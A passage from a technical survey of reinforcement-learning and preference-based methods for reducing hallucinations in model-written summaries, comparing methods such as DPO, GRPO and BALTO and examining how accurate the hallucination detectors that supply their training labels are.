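| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

DPO's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 0.04 to zero as the models grew. Even the 0.04 is uncertain, because a fuller version of the table in the appendix gives 0.75 for ordinary training at 0.5B and a standard deviation of 0.04 for DPO. Fluency after DPO was within about 0.1 points of the untrained model at every size.

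Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO helps small models most. The scoring scale may partly explain this, since the 7B model started at 0.95 and summaries that people had labeled free of hallucinations averaged only 0.97. The type of error may also matter, because a 7B model probably already gives swapped names a low probability and so learns little from rejecting them. The clinical study used the model's own errors and found a large gain at 8B, although its notes, measures and references were all different.

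The tests of data quality used only the 0.5B model. Swapping entities alone gave a faithfulness score of 0.71. Paraphrasing one sentence as well raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting half or more of the sentences brought it back to 0.71. This is consistent with the argument for small differences, though the 0.06 gap is not much larger than the spread between runs.

Using three rejected summaries for each preferred one did no better than using one. With the 0.5B model, three ways of combining the rejected summaries scored 0.73 or 0.74. The extra summaries were also more heavily rewritten, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of rejected summaries from that of their quality.

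### Limiting the loss to the labeled parts

When the two texts differ a great deal, another option is to leave the misleading parts out of the loss. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, sampled several answers to each question and had a detector label every sentence. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences became the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share became the rejected one. Plain DPO would then reward any errors in the first and penalize any correct sentences in the second. Mask-DPO replaces *r* with two partial sums:

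M⁺ = Σ [log p(s) − log p_ref(s)], for correct sentences *s* of y⁺

M⁻ = Σ [log p(s) − log p_ref(s)], for incorrect sentences *s* of y⁻

L = − log σ( β [M⁺ − M⁻] ).

The probability of each sentence still depends on the document and the sentences before it, including any that the mask leaves out.

With token labels, the same loss would also count the library pair's 16 shared tokens only in the preferred summary. They would no longer cancel, so training would raise their probability. That could help prevent both summaries from losing probability, but it would let the model lower its loss by making "Millbrook council voted" more probable, without addressing the text about the protests.

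Gu and colleagues tested the method on factual questions and biographies, not on summaries. The models answered from memory, so the labels marked false statements rather than statements unsupported by a source document. On 177 questions, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 68.4% with plain DPO and 77.5% with masking. The detector that scored these answers had also labeled the training data. FactScore, an independent measure, gave 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%, so masking still helped, but much less.

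On biographies, which were not in the training data, FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average number of false facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. SALT is the closest to a test on summaries because it penalizes only the changed words, but it finds those words by comparing two texts rather than using a detector's labels.

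## Rewards for whole summaries and for single tokens, 2023 to 2026

Preference pairs usually come from summaries collected before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new summaries throughout training, so it learns from the errors it currently makes. A program scores each summary and converts the score into a signed weight for every token, called an advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that token's probability. Dividing one score among many tokens is difficult.

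### An entailment score as the reward

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) started with T5 models already trained on XSum's reference summaries. The model wrote a summary and received a reward only at the token that ended it. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the source article entailed the summary.

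To discourage the model from earning this reward by copying or omission, every token also carries a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

rₜ = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log [ p_start(yₜ) / p(yₜ) ],

where the first term is zero except at the last token. A second network learns to predict the final reward from the words written so far. If its prediction falls after "despite" in the library summary, that word can receive a negative advantage without any label. The network has to learn from many scored summaries where such drops occur.

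The table gives results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The light penalty uses α = 0.1 and the strong penalty uses α = 0.2. The two versions also sampled summaries at different levels of randomness. The human columns are based on 100 summaries, each rated three times.

| Training | Entailed | Supported (human) | Salient (human) | Words found in article | Length | ROUGE-L |
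|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 68.9% | 21.7 | 37.6 |
| Filtering | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 69.2% | 20.7 | 36.2 |
| Tags | 71.6% | – | – | 69.8% | 20.9 | 37.6 |
| Reward, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 72.1% | 20.1 | 37.3 |
| Reward, light penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 17.7 | 34.8 |

The same classifier supplied the reward and the scores in the entailment column, but human raters also found a large gain. With the light penalty, the share of summaries they rated fully supported doubled. Copying probably explains little of this gain, because the share of summary words found in the article rose by only 6 percentage points, and deleting invented words raises that share even without more copying.

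The summaries also became 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary flipped during training with the strong penalty. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. One summary first reported that two people "have been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later version left out the suspicion of manslaughter and changed the boy's age to four.

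Raters still found the shorter summaries more salient. But a one-sentence summary can keep the main point and omit the reason for an arrest, and nobody counted how many key facts the summaries kept. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the references despite the penalty for drifting. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites a result that such penalties fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount.

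The classifier's errors also limited the gains. Most raters rejected 39 of the best model's summaries, and 28 of these had small additions such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so the reward did not train the model to remove them.

### The group-relative advantage

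Most later work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO drops the second network to save memory and compares several outputs for the same input. If the model writes *K* summaries of a document and summary *i* has reward *Rᵢ*, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_K) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_K).

Every token in summary *i* receives *Aᵢ*. Training then raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to *Aᵢ*, with a limit on how far the probability can move before the model writes new summaries.

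Suppose the model writes eight summaries of the library story, and the reward is 1 for a summary with no hallucination and 0 otherwise. If two are faithful, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each faithful summary then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other six has −0.58. If the library summary is one of those six, each of its 20 tokens receives −0.58. The penalties total 11.5, of which only 1.7 falls on "despite street protests".

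Supported words that are penalized in hallucinated summaries also earn credit in the faithful ones, which limits the harm. If all eight summaries begin with "Millbrook council voted", the credits and penalties on those words cancel. They don't cancel for facts that appear more often in hallucinated summaries. Suppose the yearly saving appears in five of the six hallucinated summaries and one of the two faithful ones. Ignoring differences in length and context, its total advantage is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training discourages a supported fact. Longer summaries tend to contain more facts and more errors, so models may commonly learn to omit facts in this way.

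With a reward of 0 or 1, the model also learns nothing from eight summaries that all contain an error, because their rewards are equal. Using the share of supported claims as the reward usually avoids this.

### Credit for statements and sentences

Two question-answering methods gave separate credit to parts of a text. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had a model split its own answer into statements, check each against Wikipedia and rate how informative it was. Their method, RLFH, rewards correct statements and penalizes false or unverifiable ones, more heavily when they are important. It assigns this credit to the statement's last token. A separate reward for informativeness grows more slowly with each added statement, which discourages both saying nothing and padding.

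They also tried combining the same feedback into one reward per sentence or per answer. For Qwen2.5-7B writing biographies, which were not in the training data, the results were:

| Unit rewarded | Accurate facts | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% |
| Whole answer | 49.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 | 65% |
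| Sentence | 50.6% | 19.7 | 18.4 | 64% |
| Statement | 52.3% | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% |

Rewarding smaller units of text made the answers more accurate, but the model also gave fewer correct facts and refused more often, even though it was rewarded for informativeness. This loss of correct facts is not inevitable. For Llama 3.1 8B, statement rewards raised accuracy from 48.7% to 55.8% and barely changed the number of correct facts.

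*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces FSPO, which starts with GRPO's advantage for the whole response and changes its sign for some sentences. The advantage is always positive for sentences that the evidence entails and negative for those it contradicts. Other sentences keep the response's advantage. That last rule suits reasoning, where a sentence such as "Wait, let me check" needs no evidence, but in a summary it would give an extrinsic hallucination a positive advantage if the summary scored well overall.

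Li and Ng tested FSPO on mathematics and factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers from 38.2% to 58.4%. The size of each token's advantage still depends on the score of the whole response, so a minor error and a serious one in the same answer get equal weight.

### How BALTO assigns credit

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed the response score and set each token's advantage from labels. The model writes eight responses to a prompt. A larger language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, lists the factual claims in each response, compares them with the source and copies out the shortest wrong part of every false or unsupported claim. In the claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", the wrong part might be only "11.4%". If the larger model cannot isolate the wrong part, the whole claim counts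 as wrong.

A program then finds those words in the response and sorts the tokens into three groups. Tokens in a wrong part are hallucinated, tokens in supported claims are faithful, and everything else is neutral, including the correct words of a wrong claim unless a supported claim also uses them. With *N⁻* hallucinated tokens and *N⁺* faithful ones, the advantages are

A = −1 for each hallucinated token,

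A = N⁻ / N⁺ for each faithful token,

A = 0 for each neutral token.

In the library summary, "despite", "street" and "protests" each get an advantage of −1. The 12 supported tokens share a total of +3, so each gets +0.25, and the other five get 0. The advantages add up to zero. Adding more supported facts would divide the same positive total among more tokens, which removes the incentive to pad.

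A response with no hallucinations gets zero everywhere, for the same reason. A supported fact therefore earns credit only in a response that also contains an error, and nothing directly rewards a summary for being both complete and faithful.

An advantage of −1 on a token with probability *p* pushes its raw score down with a strength of 1 − p, exactly as gradient ascent does. The important difference is that BALTO penalizes only tokens the model has just written. A token with probability *p* turns up in a share *p* of the samples, so its average push is

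p × (1 − p),

which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. The push fades as the error becomes rare, and the limit on each update gives further protection.

Li and colleagues' description of the method as moving probability from hallucinated content to faithful content is only loosely true. The probability that "despite" loses goes to other tokens that could follow "yearly", such as the full stop, not to "library" or "June". Equal totals of advantage also don't produce equal pushes. If the three hallucinated tokens each have a probability of 0.3 and the 12 supported ones each have 0.9, the downward pushes add up to 2.1 and the upward ones to 0.3 (before the program divides both by the number of factual tokens).

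### The variance argument

Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from a few samples, and a noisy estimate can make training unstable. Li and colleagues compare this noise for the two methods. For responses of *T* tokens, with σ² as the variance of one token's gradient, they prove that

variance under GRPO ≥ T σ²

variance under BALTO ≤ 4 E[(N⁻)²] σ²,

where E[(N⁻)²] is the average squared number of hallucinated tokens. BALTO is therefore less noisy whenever 4 E[(N⁻)²] < T. The upper bound covers the worst case, in which all the token gradients reinforce each other. The sizes of BALTO's advantages add up to at most 2N⁻, and squaring that gives the 4(N⁻)².

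The proof assumes that all responses have the same length, that every token's gradient varies in the same way, and that the average correlation between tokens is not negative. It applies before the program limits the update or divides by length. It compares only the variance among responses with the same reward and the same pattern of labels, not the total variance.

The condition requires more than hallucinations being rare. If every response looked like the library summary, the guarantee would fail, because 4 × 3² = 36 exceeds 20. In a financial question set that Li and colleagues examined, 2.8% of tokens were hallucinated on average. At exactly that rate, the condition holds only for responses shorter than about 325 tokens.

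BALTO could still be less noisy when the guarantee fails. With uncorrelated gradients, the library summary's variance would be (3 + 12 × 0.25²)σ² = 3.75σ², compared with an average of 20σ² for GRPO. In training, BALTO's gradients averaged 0.020 in size, while those of the other reinforcement learning methods averaged 0.145 to 0.214. But multiplying every advantage by a tenth would also shrink the gradients. Learning depends on the noise relative to the useful signal, which the theorem does not address.

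A related argument is that a model learns little from GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward when nearly every response contains an error. When errors are very rare, the penalty for an error grows without limit in theory, although with eight responses it cannot exceed 2.65. BALTO's penalty is always −1 per hallucinated token. This is an advantage over the 0-or-1 reward in particular, since a reward based on the share of supported claims can still differ among eight flawed responses.

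### Results with two model sizes

The tests used three benchmarks. ConFiQA contains only questions about passages with deliberately altered facts, and FinLLM-Eval contains only financial questions. *SOPO* (2026) explains that the third, RAGTruth, combines summarization, question answering and descriptions of structured data. Li and colleagues do not report results for its summaries separately, so none of their results measures summarization alone.

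Each cell in the table has three percentages. The first is the share of responses in which the evaluator found no hallucination. The second, called informativeness, is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt. The third is the product of the first two. Ordinary training used corrected responses, and DPO used pairs of corrected and original responses.

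| Model | Training | RAGTruth | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 40.4 / – / 40.4 | 68.2 / – / 68.2 | 34.6 / – / 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 56.2 / 66.7 / 37.5 | 71.2 / 68.0 / 48.4 | 48.1 / 70.7 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 52.4 / 11.6 / 6.1 | 72.8 / 84.0 / 61.2 | 41.4 / 60.2 / 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, 0 or 1 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 |
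| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, share of claims | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | FSPO | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | BALTO | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 62.2 / – / 62.2 | 80.3 / – / 80.3 | 57.1 / – / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, 0 or 1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 |
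| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, share of claims | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | FSPO | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | BALTO | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 |

On RAGTruth, BALTO raised the share of hallucination-free responses from 40.4% to 98.4% for the 8B model. Its informativeness was 71.1%, meaning that 71.1% of the responses had at least as many claims as before. Hallucinated claims count too, so the library summary would score zero for informativeness if the model only deleted the hallucinated protests.

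Nearly 60% of the untrained 8B model's responses on RAGTruth contained a hallucination, so deleted errors could explain the whole drop in claims. Deleted errors cannot explain the whole drop for the 4B model on FinLLM-Eval, because 57.9% of responses lost claims but only 42.9% of the originals contained a hallucination. At least 15% of the responses therefore lost claims even though the original was entirely faithful.

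Training lowered the 4B model's combined score on two of the three benchmarks, from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. The comparison favors the untrained model, which gets full marks for informativeness because the measure uses its responses as the standard. A second set of responses from the same model would sometimes contain fewer claims and score lower. This advantage probably doesn't explain all of the 20-point drop on FinLLM-Eval.

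GRPO with a single score as its reward, the share of supported claims, also achieved much of BALTO's gain. It reached 92.0% faithfulness and a combined score of 67.9 for the 8B model on RAGTruth. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 450 responses. At that size, BALTO's 6-point lead in faithfulness is well beyond chance, but its 2-point lead in the combined score is not. The FinLLM-Eval figures are consistent with 133 responses, in which case the difference between 92.5% and 91.7% is one response.

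DPO did very badly on RAGTruth, where only 11.6% of its responses had as many claims as the original. It had done much better in the clinical study by Seethakantha and colleagues, whose revision prompt asked for missing facts. The correction prompt used on RAGTruth allowed whole sentences to be deleted, so the preference pairs may have taught the model to delete content.

The evaluator that supplied BALTO's training labels also scored its responses, but a separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, mostly preferred them too. On RAGTruth, it preferred BALTO to all three reinforcement learning baselines at both model sizes. On FinLLM-Eval, however, it preferred GRPO with the share-of-claims reward to BALTO for the 4B model, by 57.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B on RAGTruth, BALTO raised faithfulness from 39.6% to 96.7%, and its combined score of 66.8 was 3 points above FSPO's.

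Li and colleagues did not measure copying. In another test on MT-RAG, a set of conversations with reference answers, word recall rose from 44.7% to 47.4% and precision from 35.0% to 40.8%. Because recall rose too, the model did not seem to gain precision on MT-RAG by leaving out content.

### How much credit supported tokens should get

The most useful experiments used Qwen3-8B and changed one part of BALTO at a time. Li and colleagues did not run RLFH directly but used fixed credits of 0.3 and 1 in its place. The cells show the same three percentages as before.

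| Credit for supported tokens | RAGTruth | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (N⁻ / N⁺) | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 |
| None | 86.0 / 64.0 / 55.0 | 91.3 / 92.2 / 84.2 | 78.2 / 36.1 / 28.2 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 56.0 / 81.3 / 45.5 | 84.0 / 93.2 / 78.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 / 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 72.2 / 89.8 / 64.8 | 76.3 / 90.2 / 68.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 / 38.4 |
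| Half the balanced amount | – | – | 87.5 / 43.4 / 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced amount | – | – | 90.2 / 54.1 / 48.8 |
| Balanced, but whole claims penalized | – | – | 82.4 / 46.8 / 38.6 |

Penalties without any positive credit lowered both faithfulness and informativeness, so the positive credit does more than preserve length. A fixed credit of 0.3 is far too large when errors are rare. If 2.8% of a response's tokens are hallucinated and half state supported facts, a credit of about 0.06 balances the total reward for supported tokens against the total penalty. At 0.3, the reward would be more than five times the penalty, and the model could gain more by adding facts than by avoiding errors.

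It is less certain that the exact balance is the best setting. Doubling the credit lowered faithfulness by only 2.3 points and informativeness by 3.8, a difference of a few responses in a test set of this size. Oddly, a fixed credit of 0.3 gave lower faithfulness than a credit of 1 on two benchmarks. Differences between training runs could explain that, since each result seems to come from one run.

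Penalizing whole claims lowered both measures by about 10 points. This result tests the benefit of small labels directly, which Huang and colleagues' study of span labels did not do. In the revenue example, penalizing the whole claim would also penalize "total revenue" and "2024", which the model needs for a correct answer. Mislabeling supported tokens as hallucinated lowered the measures by a similar amount.

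### Finding important tokens without labels

A method tested only on news summaries tries to improve credit without a detector. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAO*, hid a random half of the source document's tokens and measured how much the probability of each summary token changed. If *d* is the change in log-probability, the token's importance is

I = exp(d) − d − 1,

which is zero when nothing changes. Training updates only the 40% of tokens with the highest importance, and it gives more weight to summaries with a high average.

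TIAO resembles MUFASSA, but it can hinder the removal of extrinsic hallucinations. Its formula, applied to the MUFASSA examples, gives the supported verb "make" an importance of 2.1 and the unsupported name "Kezia" only 0.0004. TIAO would probably leave "Kezia" out of the update, so a poor score for the summary would not make the name less likely.

On CNN/DM, TIAO raised the consistency score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.820 to 0.946, compared with 0.903 for GRPO. Relevance rose from 0.874 to 0.966. The scores come from UniEval, which also supplied the reward, with no human ratings. On the same consistency measure, PEGASUS scored 0.939 and GPT-4 only 0.840. Models trained on CNN/DM copy heavily, so the consistency score may well favor copying.

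### Rewarding faithfulness and writing quality together

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, addressed the loss of quality by adding a second reward. They trained Qwen models on summaries, questions and creative writing together. Their reward model marks hallucinated spans and compares the quality of the writing with a reference answer. The reward is

R = 1 + writing reward, if it finds no hallucinated span

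R = −(length of hallucinated spans / length of response), otherwise.

The library summary would get −0.19 because "despite street protests" takes up 23 of its 119 characters. Good writing could not make up for the error. HARPO uses the spans only to calculate this score. GRPO then gives every token the same advantage, so the penalty also applies to supported words.

Creative writing makes up 95% of training at the start and gradually falls to 5%. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The summaries cover 831 documents from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. The last two columns are scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses in pairs.

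| Training | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training on either reward alone worsened the quality the other reward targeted. HARPO came close to the lowest hallucination rate and still improved creative writing. The other four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, also improved on both measures. For Qwen3-8B, the share of summaries with hallucinations fell from 4.9% to 1.6%, and the creative writing score rose from 33.8 to 41.4.

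The order of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the conditional reward. With the data mixed at random, HARPO's hallucination rate on summaries was 4.1%, no lower than when the two rewards were averaged. When training moved from faithful tasks to creative ones, the rate rose to 9.6%, above the untrained model's, perhaps because models retain more of their most recent training.

Yu and colleagues used the same reward model to judge hallucinations in training and in the tests, and they ran each experiment once. They also tracked the length of the summaries, which grew steadily with the writing reward alone and shrank with the faithfulness reward alone. HARPO's summaries grew at first and then leveled off. Without a count of the key facts, it is unclear whether HARPO's summaries covered more of the document or only used more words.

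## How accurate the labels are and what wrong labels do

BALTO and HARPO rely on a language model to detect hallucinated words in a summary. If the detector marks the wrong words, training discourages supported content or leaves errors in place. Researchers measure how often detectors make these mistakes by comparing their labels with human labels.

### The RAGTruth corpus

Many recent detectors are tested on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of model-written text in which people marked the hallucinated spans. It contains 17,790 responses to 2,965 inputs, each given to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Of the responses, 5,658 are news summaries, two thirds of them based on CNN/DM articles. The other responses answer questions or describe restaurants and bars from structured data.

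The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related subject. Two of them labeled each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Details that may be true but are missing from the source, such as a local officer's name, count as hallucinations. These details have an extra mark so that other researchers can exclude them.

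The annotators found hallucinations in 30% of the summaries, with rates from 6% for GPT-3.5 to 65% for Mistral 7B. But the hallucinated passages are short. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) reports that only 2.9% of the characters in the test summaries are hallucinated. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a median span length of five words across the whole corpus. About a tenth of the spans are single words, and another tenth are longer than 20 words.

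### How well detectors find hallucinated spans

On RAGTruth, precision is the share of the characters marked by the detector that people also marked. Recall is the share of the characters marked by people that the detector found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the library summary, "despite street protests" has 23 characters. A detector that marks only "street protests" has a precision of 1, a recall of 15/23 (0.65) and an F1 of 0.79.

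The table gives results for RAGTruth's summaries, mostly from *SOPO*. The scores for the fine-tuned Llama model and the masked-word detector come from Yamada and Arase, who developed the detector. The first row is calculated from the share of hallucinated characters.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking everything | 2.9% | 100% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 24.9% | 68.4% | 36.5% |
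| Masked-word detector | 42.8% | 38.0% | 40.3% |
| LettuceDetect, a token classifier | 60.2% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 64.1% | 37.9% | 47.6% |
| o3, prompted | 40.7% | 60.1% | 48.5% |
| SOPO, 4B | 70.1% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| RL4HS, 14B | 64.2% | 52.3% | 57.6% |

The two best detectors write out their reasoning before listing the hallucinated spans, and both were trained by reinforcement learning with F1 as the reward. During SOPO's training, a larger model also commented on failed attempts without revealing the answer. The two detectors do far better than marking all the text as hallucinated, a baseline that Zhou and colleagues' 2020 detector barely beat on XSum. The two detectors still miss about half of the hallucinated text.

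For training, wrongly marking supported text matters as much as missing hallucinations. About 290 of every 10,000 characters of summary text are hallucinated. At the rates in the table, SOPO would correctly mark 134 of them and wrongly mark 57 supported characters. GPT-5 would correctly mark 198 but also wrongly mark nearly 600 supported characters.

Huang and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's span labels against human ones. The closest evidence comes from *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o judged whole RAGTruth summaries after reasoning about them. GPT-4o flagged 79.9% of the hallucinated summaries, and 70.0% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated.

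Contradictions are especially hard to find. Yamada and Arase's detector masks each word and tries to recover it from the source, because supported words should be easier to recover. In a check of 700 words from answers and summaries, it misjudged 32 of the 41 words that contradicted the source, but only 12 of the 71 that added something new. In one answer, a law applied to employers with "twenty or more" workers, but the number in the source was four to fifteen. The detector may miss a wrong number because the source has a similar phrase in the same place.

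Two other detectors from 2026 label single tokens, but their tests did not include summaries. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on the same answer with and without the source and compares the model's internal representations of each token. It corrects the difference for information that reached the token through earlier words, and a classifier then uses the result to label the token. CORTEX ranked first among six methods on RAGTruth's question-answering section.

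*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector, TokenHD, on mathematical solutions labeled by four other models. On one benchmark, training raised the smallest version's F1 on flawed solutions from 9.9% to 63.6%, above the 55.1% of a model about 50 times its size. But the share of tokens it wrongly marked in correct solutions also rose, from 1.1% to 5.2%. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels, so these scores measure agreement with those two models.

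### Errors in the human labels

Some of the false marks in the RAGTruth results may be real errors that the annotators missed. When two people relabeled 408 RAGTruth answers and summaries for *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865. On the new labels, LettuceDetect had 91.2% precision but only 13.5% recall. The tenfold increase in spans suggests that the new annotators also applied a stricter standard.

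Yu and colleagues then relabeled nearly the whole test set. A language model disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 responses (58%), and two of the researchers decided each of these cases. They kept the original labels for the other responses after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correct. On the new labels, LettuceDetect had a precision of 72.7% and a recall of 29.4%. GPT-5 might also score better on the new labels, but they did not include it in their comparison.

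Vectara's detector, the kind of tool behind its leaderboard, flagged 26.9% of the hallucinated responses in the 408-response set and 60.8% in the larger one. If it misses as large a share of the errors in the leaderboard's summaries, the published hallucination rates are too low.

How a model is prompted can greatly affect the accuracy of its labels. Yu and colleagues' method has GPT-4o mini split a response into claims, check each one against overlapping sections of the source, and check it again against the full source. This method had a span F1 of 40.4% on the 408 responses, compared with 8.1% for the same model when given a single prompt to identify the hallucinated spans.

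### BALTO's evaluator

BALTO's evaluator also works claim by claim. Li and colleagues had people check its work on 90 responses, 30 from each of the three benchmarks:

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the factual claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging which claims are hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Finding the wrong words in those claims | 94.6% | 89.8% |

Nearly one in five of the claims it rejected was therefore supported. The last row covers only claims it had correctly judged to be hallucinated. If errors at the three steps are independent, roughly 77% of the tokens it penalizes are hallucinated, and it penalizes roughly 74% of all hallucinated tokens. These figures are better than any in the RAGTruth table, but the responses and annotators were different, and at least two thirds of the responses were not summaries.

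Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are, so it can fall as training makes them rarer. If 10% of claims are hallucinated at first, the evaluator's precision and recall imply that it wrongly rejects about 2.4% of supported claims. If training reduces hallucinations to 1% of claims and the evaluator's error rates stay the same, its precision falls to about 28%, and most of the penalties would fall on supported claims.

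### Missed errors and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by corrupting some of the labels while training Qwen3-8B on financial questions. The combined score is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness.

| Labels used for training | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's labels | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
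| 20% of supported tokens marked as hallucinated | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

False alarms did more damage than missed hallucinations, mainly because there are many more supported tokens to mislabel. At the same rates as before, 1,000 tokens include 28 that are hallucinated and 500 that state supported facts. Missing 20% of the hallucinated tokens removes about six penalties, but mislabeling 20% of the supported tokens adds 100 false penalties to the 28 correct ones, so 78% of the penalties fall on supported text.

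Per wrong label, misses lowered the combined score more than false alarms did. The score fell by 4.9 points for about six missed tokens and by 20.4 points for 100 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 20% is also much higher than a good detector's. On RAGTruth's summaries, SOPO wrongly marks about 0.6% of the supported characters and GPT-5 about 6%.

BALTO's balancing rule softens the effect of random false alarms. With 128 penalized tokens and 400 left in the supported group, each supported token gets a credit of 128/400, or 0.32, instead of 28/500, or 0.056. Averaged over all 500 tokens that are really supported, the advantage is

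(400 × 0.32 − 100) / 500 = 0.056,

the same as with correct labels. The harm must therefore come largely from noise. If the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated, the noise grows with the sum of the squared advantages, which rises from about 30 to 169. Responses with no hallucinations, which should get no update at all, also receive random penalties and credits.

A real detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it always rejects a certain kind of supported statement, the penalties don't cancel out, and the model learns to avoid such statements. When misses are random, every kind of error still receives 80% of its penalties, but if the detector never flags wrong dates, the model isn't trained to correct them. The experiment may therefore understate the harm from a real detector with the same error rates. It also covers only one model and one kind of question.

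### Grading a model with its own detector

Consistent misses also distort the measured results if the same detector labels the training data and scores the trained model. If a detector finds 46% of hallucinated text, as SOPO does on summaries, and training removes everything it can find and nothing else, the measured reduction in hallucination will be 100%, but the true reduction will be 46%.

The table compares results from the source of the labels or reward with results from an outside check. Each pair gives the score before training, or after ordinary training, followed by the score with the new method.

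| Study or method | Source of labels or reward | Score from the same source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett | Arc detector | Summaries with errors: 74.0%, 61.4% | Human factuality: 37.4, 46.5 |
| Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini (French) | INFUSE | 38.1, 47.5 | UniEval: 55.2, 57.2; human faithfulness: 2.10, 2.96 |
| Roit and colleagues | Entailment classifier | Entailed: 63.9%, 94.7% | Human support: 27.3%, 56.6% |
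| Mask-DPO (questions) | Sentence detector | Correct: 49.2%, 77.5% | FactScore: 19.4%, 25.6% |
| Huang and colleagues (unlikelihood) | GPT-4o | G-Eval: 4.58, 4.75 | AlignScore: 0.900, 0.918 |
| BALTO (RAGTruth, 8B) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Faithful: 40.4%, 98.4% | Preferences of DeepSeek-v3.2 |
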